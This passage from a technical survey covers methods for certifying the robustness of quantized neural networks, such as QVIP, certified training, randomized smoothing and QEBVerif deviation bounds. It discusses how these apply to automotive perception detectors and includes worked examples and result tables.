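*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) encodes this staircase directly using integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Rounding and clamping aren't linear, but the neuron has a limited number of possible outputs, so each output can have its own yes-or-no variable.

One neuron in their example has two integer inputs, x₁ and x₂:

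z = (9x₁ − 20x₂) / 16

y = clamp(round(z), 0, 63)

Let x₁ lie between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. The lowest possible z is (54 − 120) / 16 = −4.125, and the highest is 126 / 16 = 7.875. The output y is therefore a whole number from 0 to 8, and nine variables v₀ to v₈ are enough instead of 64. Each is either 0 or 1, and M is a number larger than z can ever be:

v₀ + v₁ + … + v₈ = 1

y = 0v₀ + 1v₁ + 2v₂ + … + 8v₈

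z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 7.5v₇ + Mv₈

z ≥ −Mv₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 7.5v₈

The first line makes exactly one variable equal to 1, and the second sets y to the matching output. The last two lines keep z within the interval that rounds to this output. For x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2, z is 3.125. Only v₃ fits, because 3.125 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so y is 3. For x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 6, z is −4.125. Only v₀ fits, because of the lower clamp, so y is 0.

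The full problem contains four such lines for each neuron, a range for each pixel, and a condition that the network picks a wrong class. If the problem has no solution, the network is robust over those ranges. The encoding is exact, but the solver, Gurobi, calculates in floating point and tolerates tiny violations of the constraints, so the result holds only if these tolerances don't change the answer.

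Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved SMT method on 6-bit MNIST networks. Each case had a limit of two hours on a single processor thread.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Radius in pixel levels | Solved by the SMT method | Solved by QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
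| 64 and 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |

The earlier success rates probably belong to a smaller network than the one Henzinger and colleagues describe, which has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Zhang and colleagues took their network from that paper but list it as having only one hidden layer, of 64 neurons, and the SMT method's results on it closely match the published ones.

More bits didn't make QVIP slower. At a radius of 6 levels, it solved only 4% of the cases for the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, but all of them for the 8-bit version, in about half a second each. Zhang and colleagues found that cases are hardest near the largest radius at which the network is still robust. They had trained a separate network for each bit width with quantization-aware training, and the 8-bit networks stayed robust at larger radii, so their cases were still easy at a radius of 6.

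### Networks quantized by PyTorch

The methods described so far assume that all scales are powers of two, so that a chip can convert between them by shifting bits. PyTorch allows any positive real number as a scale and adds an offset. Huang and colleagues were the first to encode this scheme exactly. A neuron's output before the max(0, ·) step is

y = clamp(round(z_y + (s_w × s_x / s_y) × Σ(w − z_w)(x − z_x) + b))

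Here w and x are the integer weights and inputs, b is a constant, and each s is the scale and each z the offset of the quantity in its subscript. The sum is an integer, but the factor multiplying it usually isn't. Two inequalities keep the rounded value within half a step of the exact one. Each side of the clamp needs two binary variables regardless of the number of possible outputs, so the problem is much smaller than in QVIP.

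The system uses the integer program only for the difficult cases, because bound propagation proves many images robust at small radii and a gradient search finds many attacks at large ones. The largest network in the experiments has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and also classifies MNIST digits. With 30 minutes per image and a radius of 4 levels, the system proved 88% of the images robust, found attacks on 1% and left 11% undecided. At 8 levels, it proved 16% robust and left 82% undecided. A small convolutional network with a single four-channel filter layer was much easier to verify, with only 1% undecided at 8 levels.

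### Binary networks and special solvers

Some researchers hope to speed up verification with Ising machines, devices that search for the best combination of many two-valued variables. Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, simulated such a machine and used it to attack binary networks with two-valued activations. They ran 2,000 searches on each of six problems, and between 53 and 1,510 searches per problem found an attack. Based on an earlier prototype chip, they estimate that the hardware would be 178 times faster than an ordinary processor.

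This is still far from a certificate, because the machine only searches for attacks. The networks distinguished the digit 0 from the digit 1 with accuracies of 16%, 70% and 56%, where guessing would give about 50%. The attacks could flip about a quarter of the input bits.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact encoding that needs fewer yes-or-no variables because it numbers the steps of the staircase in binary instead of using one variable per step. The neuron in the example above would need four variables instead of nine, and one with all 256 outputs would need eight instead of 256. On an MNIST network with ordinary ReLU neurons, which have only two pieces, the encoding halved the number of these variables without changing any verdict. The reduction matters most on Ising machines, which have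 room for few variables, but a problem with fewer variables isn't always quicker to solve.

### The distance to a production detector

None of these methods comes close to verifying a production detector. The largest network that Huang and colleagues verified has about 670,000 weights and takes 784 greyscale pixels as input. Carmakers seldom publish the size of their detectors, but the image classifier ResNet-50 gives an idea of the scale. It has about 25 million weights, 37 times as many, and usually takes 150,528 pixel values as input, 192 times as many. A detector also has to find an unknown number of objects and place a box around each, while the verified networks classify an image as one of ten digits.

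Running time can grow much faster than network size, so faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap. When Huang and colleagues ran their exact and bound-propagation methods on 20 threads instead of one, the improvement was less than 10%. Henzinger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the largest verified full-precision networks were tiny compared with those used for object detection, and verification of quantized networks was even less advanced. Other researchers try to avoid the exact search, either by training networks whose quantized form is easy to certify or by bounding the difference between the full-precision and quantized versions, as the tool QEBVerif does.

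For now, exact verification suits small networks with a narrow task and small input images, such as a classifier that reads cropped speed-limit signs.

### Integer sums in any order

The main advantage of this approach is that integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that no sum overflows the register that holds it. Floating-point addition doesn't have this property. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. With 32-bit integers, the answer is 1 either way.

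A proof about integer sums therefore holds for any kernel the compiler picks and any way the chip divides the additions among its processing units. Giacobbe and colleagues' split sum relies on the same property. A floating-point proof needs an error bound that covers every possible order of the additions.

Overflow is easy to rule out for 8-bit networks. Henzinger and colleagues give the number of bits that a sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs:

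2k + log₂(n) + 1

A filter of 3 by 3 pixels over 512 channels adds 4,608 products. With 8-bit numbers, the sum needs 16 + 12.2 + 1 bits, or 30 after rounding up, so a 32-bit register is wide enough. A narrower register that clamps intermediate sums would make the result depend on the order of addition again. If the limit is 127, then 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67, because the first sum is clamped to 127, whereas 100 − 60 + 50 gives 90.

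### Real 8-bit engines

In a real engine, only the sums are certain to have this advantage. The engine must then convert each sum to the next layer's scale, and it may do this in floating point. Suppose the exact result of a conversion is 3.49999999, which rounds to 3. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is 3.5, and an engine that rounds ties to the nearest even number, as TensorRT does, turns this into 4. The activation is then one step away from the value in the proof, and later layers can amplify the difference. This will rarely happen to a given neuron, but a detector computes millions of activations for every image.

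A verifier could allow for this by letting neighbouring intervals overlap. In the example neuron, an output of 3 would require z to lie between 2.5 − δ and 3.5 + δ, where δ is the largest possible conversion error. Near a tie, the solver could choose either output, and the proof would have to hold for both. The overlap makes the search somewhat harder, and the developer needs to know exactly how the engine converts and rounds. Engines that convert using only integer multiplication and shifts don't have this problem, because the verifier can copy each step exactly.

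A bigger difficulty is that an engine may run some layers in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point, because they lose too much accuracy at 8 bits or because the compiler has no 8-bit version of them. In those layers the order of additions can again change the result, and the exact encodings described here don't apply because they require integers in every layer. For the same reason, these encodings don't cover the newer 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

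A framework's "8-bit" network can therefore differ from the engine in the vehicle, as it did in the *AERIAL* tests. A certificate for the framework's version would be exact, but for a different computation from the one the vehicle runs. To apply to the vehicle, the proof has to use the engine's scales, rounding rules and layer formats, and the developer has to repeat it whenever a new build changes any of them.

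## Training a network so that its quantized form can be certified

Exact verification is slow partly because it must handle any network that training produces. Developers can instead train the quantized network so that a fast, simple check proves it robust on most images.

### Certified training

Simple interval bounds are too loose for most networks, as the toy network showed. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each training image, the program computes bounds over the whole perturbation set and calculates the loss from them instead of from the ordinary scores. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, give a common version:

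loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l))

Here l is the lower bound on the correct class's score, and the sum runs over the upper bounds uᵢ of all other classes. The intervals for the toy network gave "pedestrian" a worst-case margin of −0.1, which makes the loss 0.74. If training raises that margin to 2, the loss drops to 0.13. Raising the margin this far requires weights that separate the classes and keep the intervals narrow.

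The bounds become tighter if the program bounds the difference between two scores directly, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Suppose one score is 2h, the other is h, and h lies between 1 and 3. Separate bounds allow the first score to be as low as 2 and the second as high as 3, which gives a margin of −1. But the difference is h, so the margin is actually at least 1.

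Training on attacked images gives no such guarantee, because it covers only the attacks the search finds. SABR combines the two ideas by searching for an attacked image and then computing intervals for a small box around it, which gives tighter bounds and reduces accuracy less. The box misses most of the perturbation set, but this is acceptable during training because a separate check afterwards provides the certificate.

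### Intervals through a quantized neuron

The first to train quantized networks in this way were Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. Take a neuron that computes 5x₁ − 3x₂ + 6, divides by 16, rounds down and clamps to the range from 0 to 15. Let x₁ lie between 40 and 48 and x₂ between 10 and 14. The method describes each range by its midpoint and half-width:

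midpoint of the sum = 5 × 44 − 3 × 12 + 6 = 190

half-width of the sum = 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26

The half-width uses the absolute values of the weights, because a negative weight widens the range as much as a positive one of the same size. The sum therefore lies between 164 and 216. Dividing by 16 gives 10.25 and 13.5, which round down to 10 and 13, and clamping leaves these unchanged. Only the two ends need rounding and clamping, because a larger sum never leads to a smaller output.

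Rounding also blocks the gradient, because the output stays at 11 if the sum rises from 190 to 191. Lechner and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding, including that of the weights, when they compute the gradient. Attacks on quantized networks use the same workaround.

Their loss adds up the amounts by which other classes' upper bounds exceed the correct class's lower bound. If the lower bound is 40 and the upper bounds are 35, 44 and 52, the loss is 4 + 12 = 16. Once all upper bounds are below 40, the loss is zero and the intervals prove the image robust. A wider margin doesn't reduce the loss further, so the finished network may have little margin if the rounding later changes.

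To check the finished network, a program propagates the intervals for each test image through it. If the resulting intervals don't prove robustness, the program searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the range of one pixel in two and checks each half. This procedure is complete, because an integer network has a finite number of inputs and repeated splitting would eventually produce ranges that contain a single image. That could take impractically long, so Lechner and colleagues set a limit of 20 seconds per image.

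### Results on greyscale and colour images

They trained 8-bit convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has greyscale images of clothing in the same 28-by-28-pixel format. Training took 5 million steps on one graphics processor, while the radius rose from 0 to 4 pixel levels. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. At a radius of 0, this is the same as ordinary accuracy.

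| Method | MNIST, radius 0 | MNIST, radius 1 | MNIST, radius 4 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 0 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 1 | Fashion-MNIST, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Lechner and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The baselines are solver-based verifiers applied to smaller networks without certified training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect. Henzinger and colleagues also tested only some of the images, which is how 99% can exceed their ordinary accuracy. Still, the improvement at radius 4 is large, and most of it seems to come from the training, because splitting the boxes only reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images from 19.2% to 18.5%.

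The method failed on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With weak weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the network reached 83.1% ordinary accuracy but 0% certified accuracy even at radius 1. With strong weight decay, it had 28.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 but only 30.0% ordinary accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Larger networks had high accuracy but no certified robustness.

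Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clamping, which puts an upper limit on a neuron's output that full-precision networks don't have. Suppose the example neuron's inputs have wider ranges, with x₁ between 12 and 76 and x₂ between 0 and 24. The sum then lies between −6 and 386, and the bounds after rounding are −1 and 24, which clamp to 0 and 15. On the unmodified image, the neuron still outputs 11, as it should. But both bounds are at the ends of the output range, so small changes to the weights don't move them and their gradient is zero.

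The proposed remedy is to choose the number range to fit the intervals instead of the ordinary activations, at the price of coarser rounding.

### Training for several quantizations at once

A later method, CACTUS, doesn't assume a particular rounding scheme. Xu and Singh train the full-precision network together with compressed versions of it and minimize the average of their ordinary and certified losses. For quantization, they replace rounding with a search for the most harmful change to the weights, up to half a rounding step. If the losses stay low for the worst change found, they should also stay low for the rounded weights.

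Xu and Singh report better ordinary and certified accuracy than existing methods in most of the conditions they tested. A single network also works at several levels of compression without retraining, which is useful if the developer doesn't know exactly how a supplier will quantize it. But the search can miss the worst change, and it doesn't cover clamped weights or rounded activations. The method makes the quantized network more likely to be certifiable, but the developer still has to certify it.

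### Randomized smoothing with integers

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for much larger networks. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the network gives that label with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. This radius is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 2.3 of 255 levels, or a single value to change by half its range.

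The formula assumes continuous Gaussian noise, which integer hardware can't process. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) point out that rounding the noise introduces an error that the proof doesn't cover. They instead use a discrete Gaussian distribution, which assigns a probability directly to each whole-number step, and adapt the proof to it. In the adapted proof, they treat a weighted sum of such noise values as if it followed the same kind of distribution, which holds exactly only for continuous noise. The resulting error should be tiny, since even σ = 0.25 corresponds to 64 pixel levels.

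They trained 8-bit networks with this noise and with simulated rounding. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

| σ | Full precision | 8-bit, discrete noise | 8-bit, continuous noise then rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 28% | 14% |

The 8-bit version with discrete noise loses only a few percentage points. The loss in the last column is much larger and hard to attribute to rounding alone, because rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level. Clamping may also contribute.

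Lin and colleagues also certified a ResNet-50 on 100 object photographs from Caltech-101, at 224 by 224 pixels. This is far closer to a vehicle's network than anything the interval method has handled. But the certificate is weaker because it is statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an image that isn't robust.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle would have to run the network many times per image. The 8-bit version gave no answer for 15% of CIFAR-10 images with 100 runs, and for 5% with 1,000 runs. At 1,000 runs per image, a camera that takes 30 images a second would require 30,000 runs a second. Certifying the 8-bit version with 100,000 runs took 55.8 seconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 194.4 seconds for the full-precision network.

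### Choosing the bit widths

Developers can also look for a quantization that preserves robustness. Layers tolerate different amounts of rounding, so each can have its own number of bits for weights and for activations. A 20-layer network with four options for each of these numbers has 4⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 10²⁴.

*ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches these combinations with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and learns from a reward. For each choice of bit widths, the method briefly retrains the quantized network and estimates its average certified radius by randomized smoothing. The reward is the change in that radius from the original network's.

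On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the quantized ResNet-50 found by the search had an average radius of 0.472, compared with 0.488 at full precision, and its file shrank from 97 to 14 megabytes. The search added little, since a plain 4-bit version already reached 0.460. The average radius of MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for mobile devices, fell more, from 0.457 to 0.385. This matters for vehicles, which often need small, fast networks. The search took about 72 hours for ResNet-50, but a developer has to run it only once per network.

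Yang and colleagues measure computation by counting single-bit operations, but they acknowledge that this count may not reflect savings on existing hardware. For example, the Texas Instruments compiler uses at least 8 bits, so a 5-bit layer would save nothing over an 8-bit one.

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (2024) introduces Quadapter, a tool that starts from a property already proved for the full-precision network. It works backwards from the output to compute, for each layer, a range of values that guarantees the correct label. It then works forwards, giving each layer the fewest bits that keep its values within that range.

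Suppose a neuron multiplies an input between 0.4 and 0.6 by a weight of 1.3, and the later layers give the correct label if the result lies between 0.45 and 0.85. With one binary digit after the point, the weight becomes 1.5 and the result can reach 0.9, which is too high. With two digits, the weight becomes 1.25 and the result lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so Quadapter uses two.

In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with two to six hidden layers, the tool solved almost all tasks for the easiest networks. For some others, the permitted ranges became too small or the calculation took more than two hours. The tool quantizes only the weights and constants, leaving activations at full precision.

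Each robustness task also covers only a single image, whereas a vehicle needs one network for all images. Giving each layer the largest number of bits that any image requires might not work, because a network can be robust at 6 bits but not at 8, as Giacobbe and colleagues showed.

*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) uses the desired property to derive a binary network's settings before training. A correction system presented at SPLASH (2025), a conference on programming and software, detects and removes disagreements between the quantized and full-precision networks while the quantized one is running.

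### Small perturbations and classifiers

All of these methods certify classifiers, and certifying a detector's bounding boxes would need different proofs. Researchers still often test certified training on tiny images, even for full-precision networks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels.

The perturbations are also small. A radius of 4 levels is 1.6% of the brightness range, while glare, rain or a printed patch can change pixels by far more. The certified accuracy applies only to the test images, though checking whether a new camera image's label is stable would take about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

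### When the supplier's tool rounds differently

A certificate from this kind of training holds only if the vehicle's software rounds and clamps values as the simulation did. In the first example, the neuron's upper bound was 13 because the simulation rounded 13.5 down. TensorRT would round it to 14, which is outside the certified interval. New scales from a supplier's calibration could shift the bounds much further.

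*Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the simulation by training directly in 8-bit integer arithmetic. Its ResNet-18 closely matched the 32-bit version on CIFAR-10, while a larger transformer lost about 3 percentage points. This would remove one source of mismatch only if the vehicle's inference engine uses the same integer operations. The method also doesn't produce a certificate.

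Even with a mismatch, the training is useful because the weights still tend to produce narrow intervals. Propagating intervals is fast, so the developer can repeat the check with the engine's actual weights, scales and rounding rules, but only if the supplier discloses them. Some images may lose their certificates, especially those with little margin.

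## Bounding the difference between the original and the quantized network

The margin argument needs a proven limit on the deviation for every image in the perturbation set. If that limit is small enough, a developer can keep the full-precision network's certificate instead of verifying the quantized network.

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, state the problem for a full-precision network f, its quantized version q and a chosen limit ε. The task is to prove that

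|q(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the perturbation set

For classifiers, they check only the score of the class that f predicts. The margin argument also needs limits for the other classes.

Recording the direction of the deviation as well as its size can give a tighter bound on how much the margin shrinks. If every score changes by an amount between a and b, the margin shrinks by at most b − a, which happens when the correct class's score changes by a and a rival's by b. For example, if quantization lowers every score by between 0.01 and 0.04, the margin shrinks by at most 0.03. The general formula uses only the largest deviation and gives a bound of 0.08.

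### Following the difference layer by layer

An obvious way to bound the deviation is to compute the output range of each network and subtract one range from the other. A single neuron shows why this gives loose limits. In the full-precision network, the neuron multiplies its input x by 1.3. The quantized version multiplies x by 1.25 and then rounds, which moves the result by at most 0.01. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the ranges are

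full precision: 0.52 to 0.78

quantized: 0.49 to 0.76

Subtracting the ranges puts the deviation between −0.29 and 0.24. As in the toy network, the endpoints that produce these bounds can't occur together, because both neurons receive the same x.

Differential propagation subtracts first and computes the range afterwards:

(1.25 − 1.3)x ± 0.01 = −0.05x ± 0.01

This lies between −0.04 and −0.01, so the largest possible deviation is 0.04 instead of 0.29.

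The next layer inherits this deviation and adds its own. With w as the original weight, w′ as the quantized one and h as the full-precision input to the layer, the rule is

new deviation = w′ × (old deviation) + (w′ − w) × h ± half a rounding step

If quantization changes the next weight from 2.1 to 2, the first term lies between −0.08 and −0.02 and the second between −0.078 and −0.052. With a further rounding error of up to 0.01 in either direction, the total lies between −0.168 and −0.062. Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges would give −0.668 to 0.438, an interval about ten times as wide.

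Clamping complicates the bound because only the quantized neuron has an upper limit. If the first quantized neuron can't output more than 0.70, its output is up to 0.08 below the full-precision neuron's. This largest difference occurs at x = 0.6 and is twice the earlier maximum. QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations of behavior, based on whether each neuron is active for all inputs, some or none, and whether the quantized one reaches its limit.

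*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (Cooke, Mo and Xiang, 2023) merges the original and quantized networks into one whose output is the exact difference between their outputs, then bounds that difference with ordinary verification methods. However, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) found that tools designed to track differences outperform general verifiers on pairs of networks with similar weights.

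### QEBVerif's two stages

QEBVerif's first stage is differential propagation, which comes in two versions. The interval version works as in the example. The symbolic version writes the limits as linear expressions in the network's inputs, so more terms cancel before it computes any numbers.

Zhang, Song and Sun tested both on five MNIST digit classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 3 levels. The table shows the average width, at 8 bits, of the interval for the deviation of the predicted class's score.

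| Hidden layers | Separate ranges | Differential, intervals | Differential, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 |

The interval version loses its advantage as networks get deeper, and on the largest network it was no better than subtracting ranges. On that network, the symbolic version still gave an interval 36 times narrower, but it took about four and a half minutes per case.

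If the first stage can't prove the chosen limit, QEBVerif uses mixed-integer linear programming, which works like QVIP's integer programming but requires only some of the variables to be whole numbers. The constraints describe both networks, the allowed inputs and a deviation of at least ε, so the limit holds if they have no solution. QEBVerif also adds the first stage's intervals for the hidden neurons as constraints.

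In a test on digit classifiers and aircraft networks, the first stage alone proved 60% of the limits within an hour per case. Adding the second, exact stage settled 86% of the cases, and 89% with the extra constraints. Zhang, Song and Sun left the largest digit classifier out of this test to save time, so the exact stage has been tested only on the smaller ones.

They also compared deviation with robustness on 30 digit images, using the smallest classifier at 4 and 8 bits. The 8-bit version stayed robust as the radius grew from 3 to 7 levels, and its deviation hardly changed. The 4-bit version's deviations were larger and grew with the radius, and it became less robust. This fits the margin argument, but one small network is weak evidence for a general rule.

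### Zonotopes for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues bound the deviation with zonotopes and treat rounding and clamping as one operation. Suppose a neuron's sum x, measured in rounding steps, lies between −2.5 and 6.2. The neuron rounds x and replaces negative results with 0, so its output y is a whole number from 0 to 6. The method encloses this staircase between two parallel lines:

y = 0.75x + 0.75 + 1.125k

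Here k is a new variable between −1 and 1. Handling the rounding and then the clamping would take two new variables, with a combined uncertainty of 1.38 under the standard formulas instead of 1.125. Debbas and colleagues prove that no narrower strip between parallel lines contains the staircase.

The strip still includes values above the neuron's maximum output of 6, such as 6.525 at x = 6.2. A second version, the constrained zonotope, therefore adds the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 6. Finding the limits on each output score then requires solving two linear programs, which takes longer.

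They tested both versions on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows the average width of the deviation intervals for ten of these networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with every interval computed around the same input. A radius of 1 is 1/256 on the networks' normalized input scale.

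| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif's symbolic stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

At the two smallest radii, the constrained version's intervals were about 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's, and it took 65 to 80% less time. At radii of 13 and above, its intervals were wider than QEBVerif's. The plain version took about 2 milliseconds per case, and QEBVerif's symbolic stage took nearly 300 times as long.

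Much of the constrained zonotope's advantage over QEBVerif at small radii comes from the 6-bit networks. At a radius of 6, the constrained zonotope gave a width of 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 8 bits, the more relevant format for vehicles, the widths were 5.1 and 7.6. At 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly better.

The zonotope method also propagates the two networks separately and subtracts the results at the end, a step that differential propagation avoids. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that a bound on the difference is no tighter than plain subtraction unless the expressions for both computations share variables. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input variables, but the average width stayed at about 361, probably because the variables added at each neuron remained separate.

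This may explain the poor results at large radii. Going from 6 to 10 bits makes the rounding steps 16 times smaller, yet at a radius of 19 both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3%. The bounds seem to reflect mainly how much each network's output varies over the input region, and very little of the effect of quantization. Teuber and colleagues already use zonotopes to track differences between full-precision networks. Adding the joint treatment of rounding and clamping to their method seems promising.

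### Guarantees for most inputs

A worst-case limit must hold for every input, however rare. Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for many applications, so *SimCert* requires the deviation to stay within ε only for a chosen share of the perturbation set, such as 99.99%.

SimCert first uses differential propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the deviation, both linear in the inputs. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and computes how likely the deviation is to stay within ε. In one of their examples, a single input x is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the limits are

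0.09x − 0.45 ≤ deviation ≤ 0.03x + 0.40

The upper limit on the deviation never exceeds 0.43, which is below ε = 0.5. The lower limit falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, which happens for 22% of inputs. The deviation therefore stays within ε for at least 78% of inputs.

This calculation is harder with many pixels, so SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability of extreme values from the variance and the largest possible distance from the average. In the example, it guarantees a share of only 24%. An earlier tool, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the variance and guarantees 14%. On an MNIST classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Bernstein's inequality increased the average radius certified at 99.99% from 0.021 to 0.032 of the brightness range, with 15 pixels allowed to change.

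Li, Song and Li also compared the method with a worst-case bound on CIFAR-10 networks that they had pruned, or made smaller by removing parts. Giving up the guarantee for 0.01% of inputs enlarged the certified radius by 9 to 20%. That gain is modest compared with what the developer loses, because an attacker can search for inputs in the missing 0.01%. Real disturbances such as glare or dirt also violate the assumption of independence, since they change neighbouring pixels together.

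SimCert's equations track changes in the weights but contain no term for rounding activations. This omission matters because ordinary 8-bit networks round both. In a small example network in the QEBVerif paper, the largest deviation is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are quantized too.

For random disturbances, sampling may be the better choice. If 30,000 random draws produce no deviation above ε, a tester can be 95% confident that the deviation stays within ε for at least about 99.99% of disturbances, and each draw takes only one run of each network. SimCert's result has no sampling error, but it depends on linear bounds that loosen in deeper networks.

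### Deeper networks and transformers

The largest network in the QEBVerif experiments has about 4 million weights, roughly a sixth as many as ResNet-50. Depth is also an obstacle because each layer can amplify the deviation from the previous layer. Li, Liu and colleagues, who proposed the encoding for Ising machines, use a simple layer-by-layer bound to carry certificates between a pruned network and the original. Such a bound can grow at each layer by a factor equal to the largest sum of absolute weights at any of the layer's neurons. If that sum is 3 in every layer, a bound of 0.001 can grow to 59 after ten layers. The true deviation is usually far smaller because errors partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this.

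Transformers add another difficulty, because their attention layers multiply activations by each other. Attention compares a "query" vector with several "key" vectors and uses the results to average a set of "value" vectors. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) gives a bound for this step. Let B be the largest length of each kind of vector, η its largest error and n the number of entries in a query or key. The comparison scores then have an error of at most

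η_S = (η_Q × (B_K + η_K) + B_Q × η_K) / √n

and the averaged output has an error of at most η_V + B_V × η_S. With 64 entries, lengths up to 8 and errors of 0.08, or 1%, η_S is about 0.16 and the output error can reach 1.37, or 17% of the largest value vector. One attention step can thus make the bound 17 times as large.

*Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) extends a layer-by-layer bound to networks with branches and normalization layers, which many detectors contain. The bound holds only with a stated probability, so it can't replace a worst-case limit in the margin argument.

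### Comparison with a perception network's margins

Nobody seems to have compared these bounds with the margins of a camera detector, but the MNIST results give some idea of what they demand. If the other classes' deviations have the same interval as the predicted class's, the margin must exceed the interval's width. Teuber and colleagues show how to translate this into the confidence that a classifier reports. A confidence of c guarantees a margin of at least

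ln(c / (1 − c))

For the smallest digit classifier, whose interval had a width of 0.89, a confidence of 71% is enough. The classifier with two layers of 512 neurons needs 92%, and the largest one needs 99.8%. The network must keep this confidence on every image in the perturbation set. It might do so for a clearly visible pedestrian, but a confidence of 70% for a distant one would be below even the lowest of the three thresholds.

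The required margin is so large partly because the argument combines the verifier's underestimate of the margin with the deviation bound's overestimate of the change. A developer who can run bound propagation on the quantized network may therefore do better to check its robustness directly, as Lechner and colleagues do. Bounding the deviation makes more sense if the original certificate came from a slow exact method, or if one bound can preserve several properties proved over the same set of inputs.

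Bounding the difference also suits a detector's box coordinates. If the developer tolerates a shift of 3 pixels and can prove that quantization moves no edge of a box by more than 2, it is enough for the original network's box to be accurate to within 1 pixel over the perturbation set. The worst-case methods described here cannot yet produce such a bound for a full-size detector.

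## Carrying a proof over to a retrained network

Retraining can change every weight and, unlike rounding, has no fixed limit on how far each one moves. Most methods for reusing an old proof only save time, because a verifier still checks the new network in full. A proof that the old and new networks agree can keep old certificates valid. Developers can also certify a region of weights before retraining, so that an update inside the region needs no further verification.

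### Reusing the ranges of each layer

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes an early method from automotive research. It starts from the ranges that bound propagation computes for every neuron. In the old proof, values within one layer's ranges always lead to values within the next layer's ranges, and the last layer's ranges contain only safe outputs. After retraining, a verifier checks whether each new layer still maps the previous layer's old ranges into its own old ranges. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

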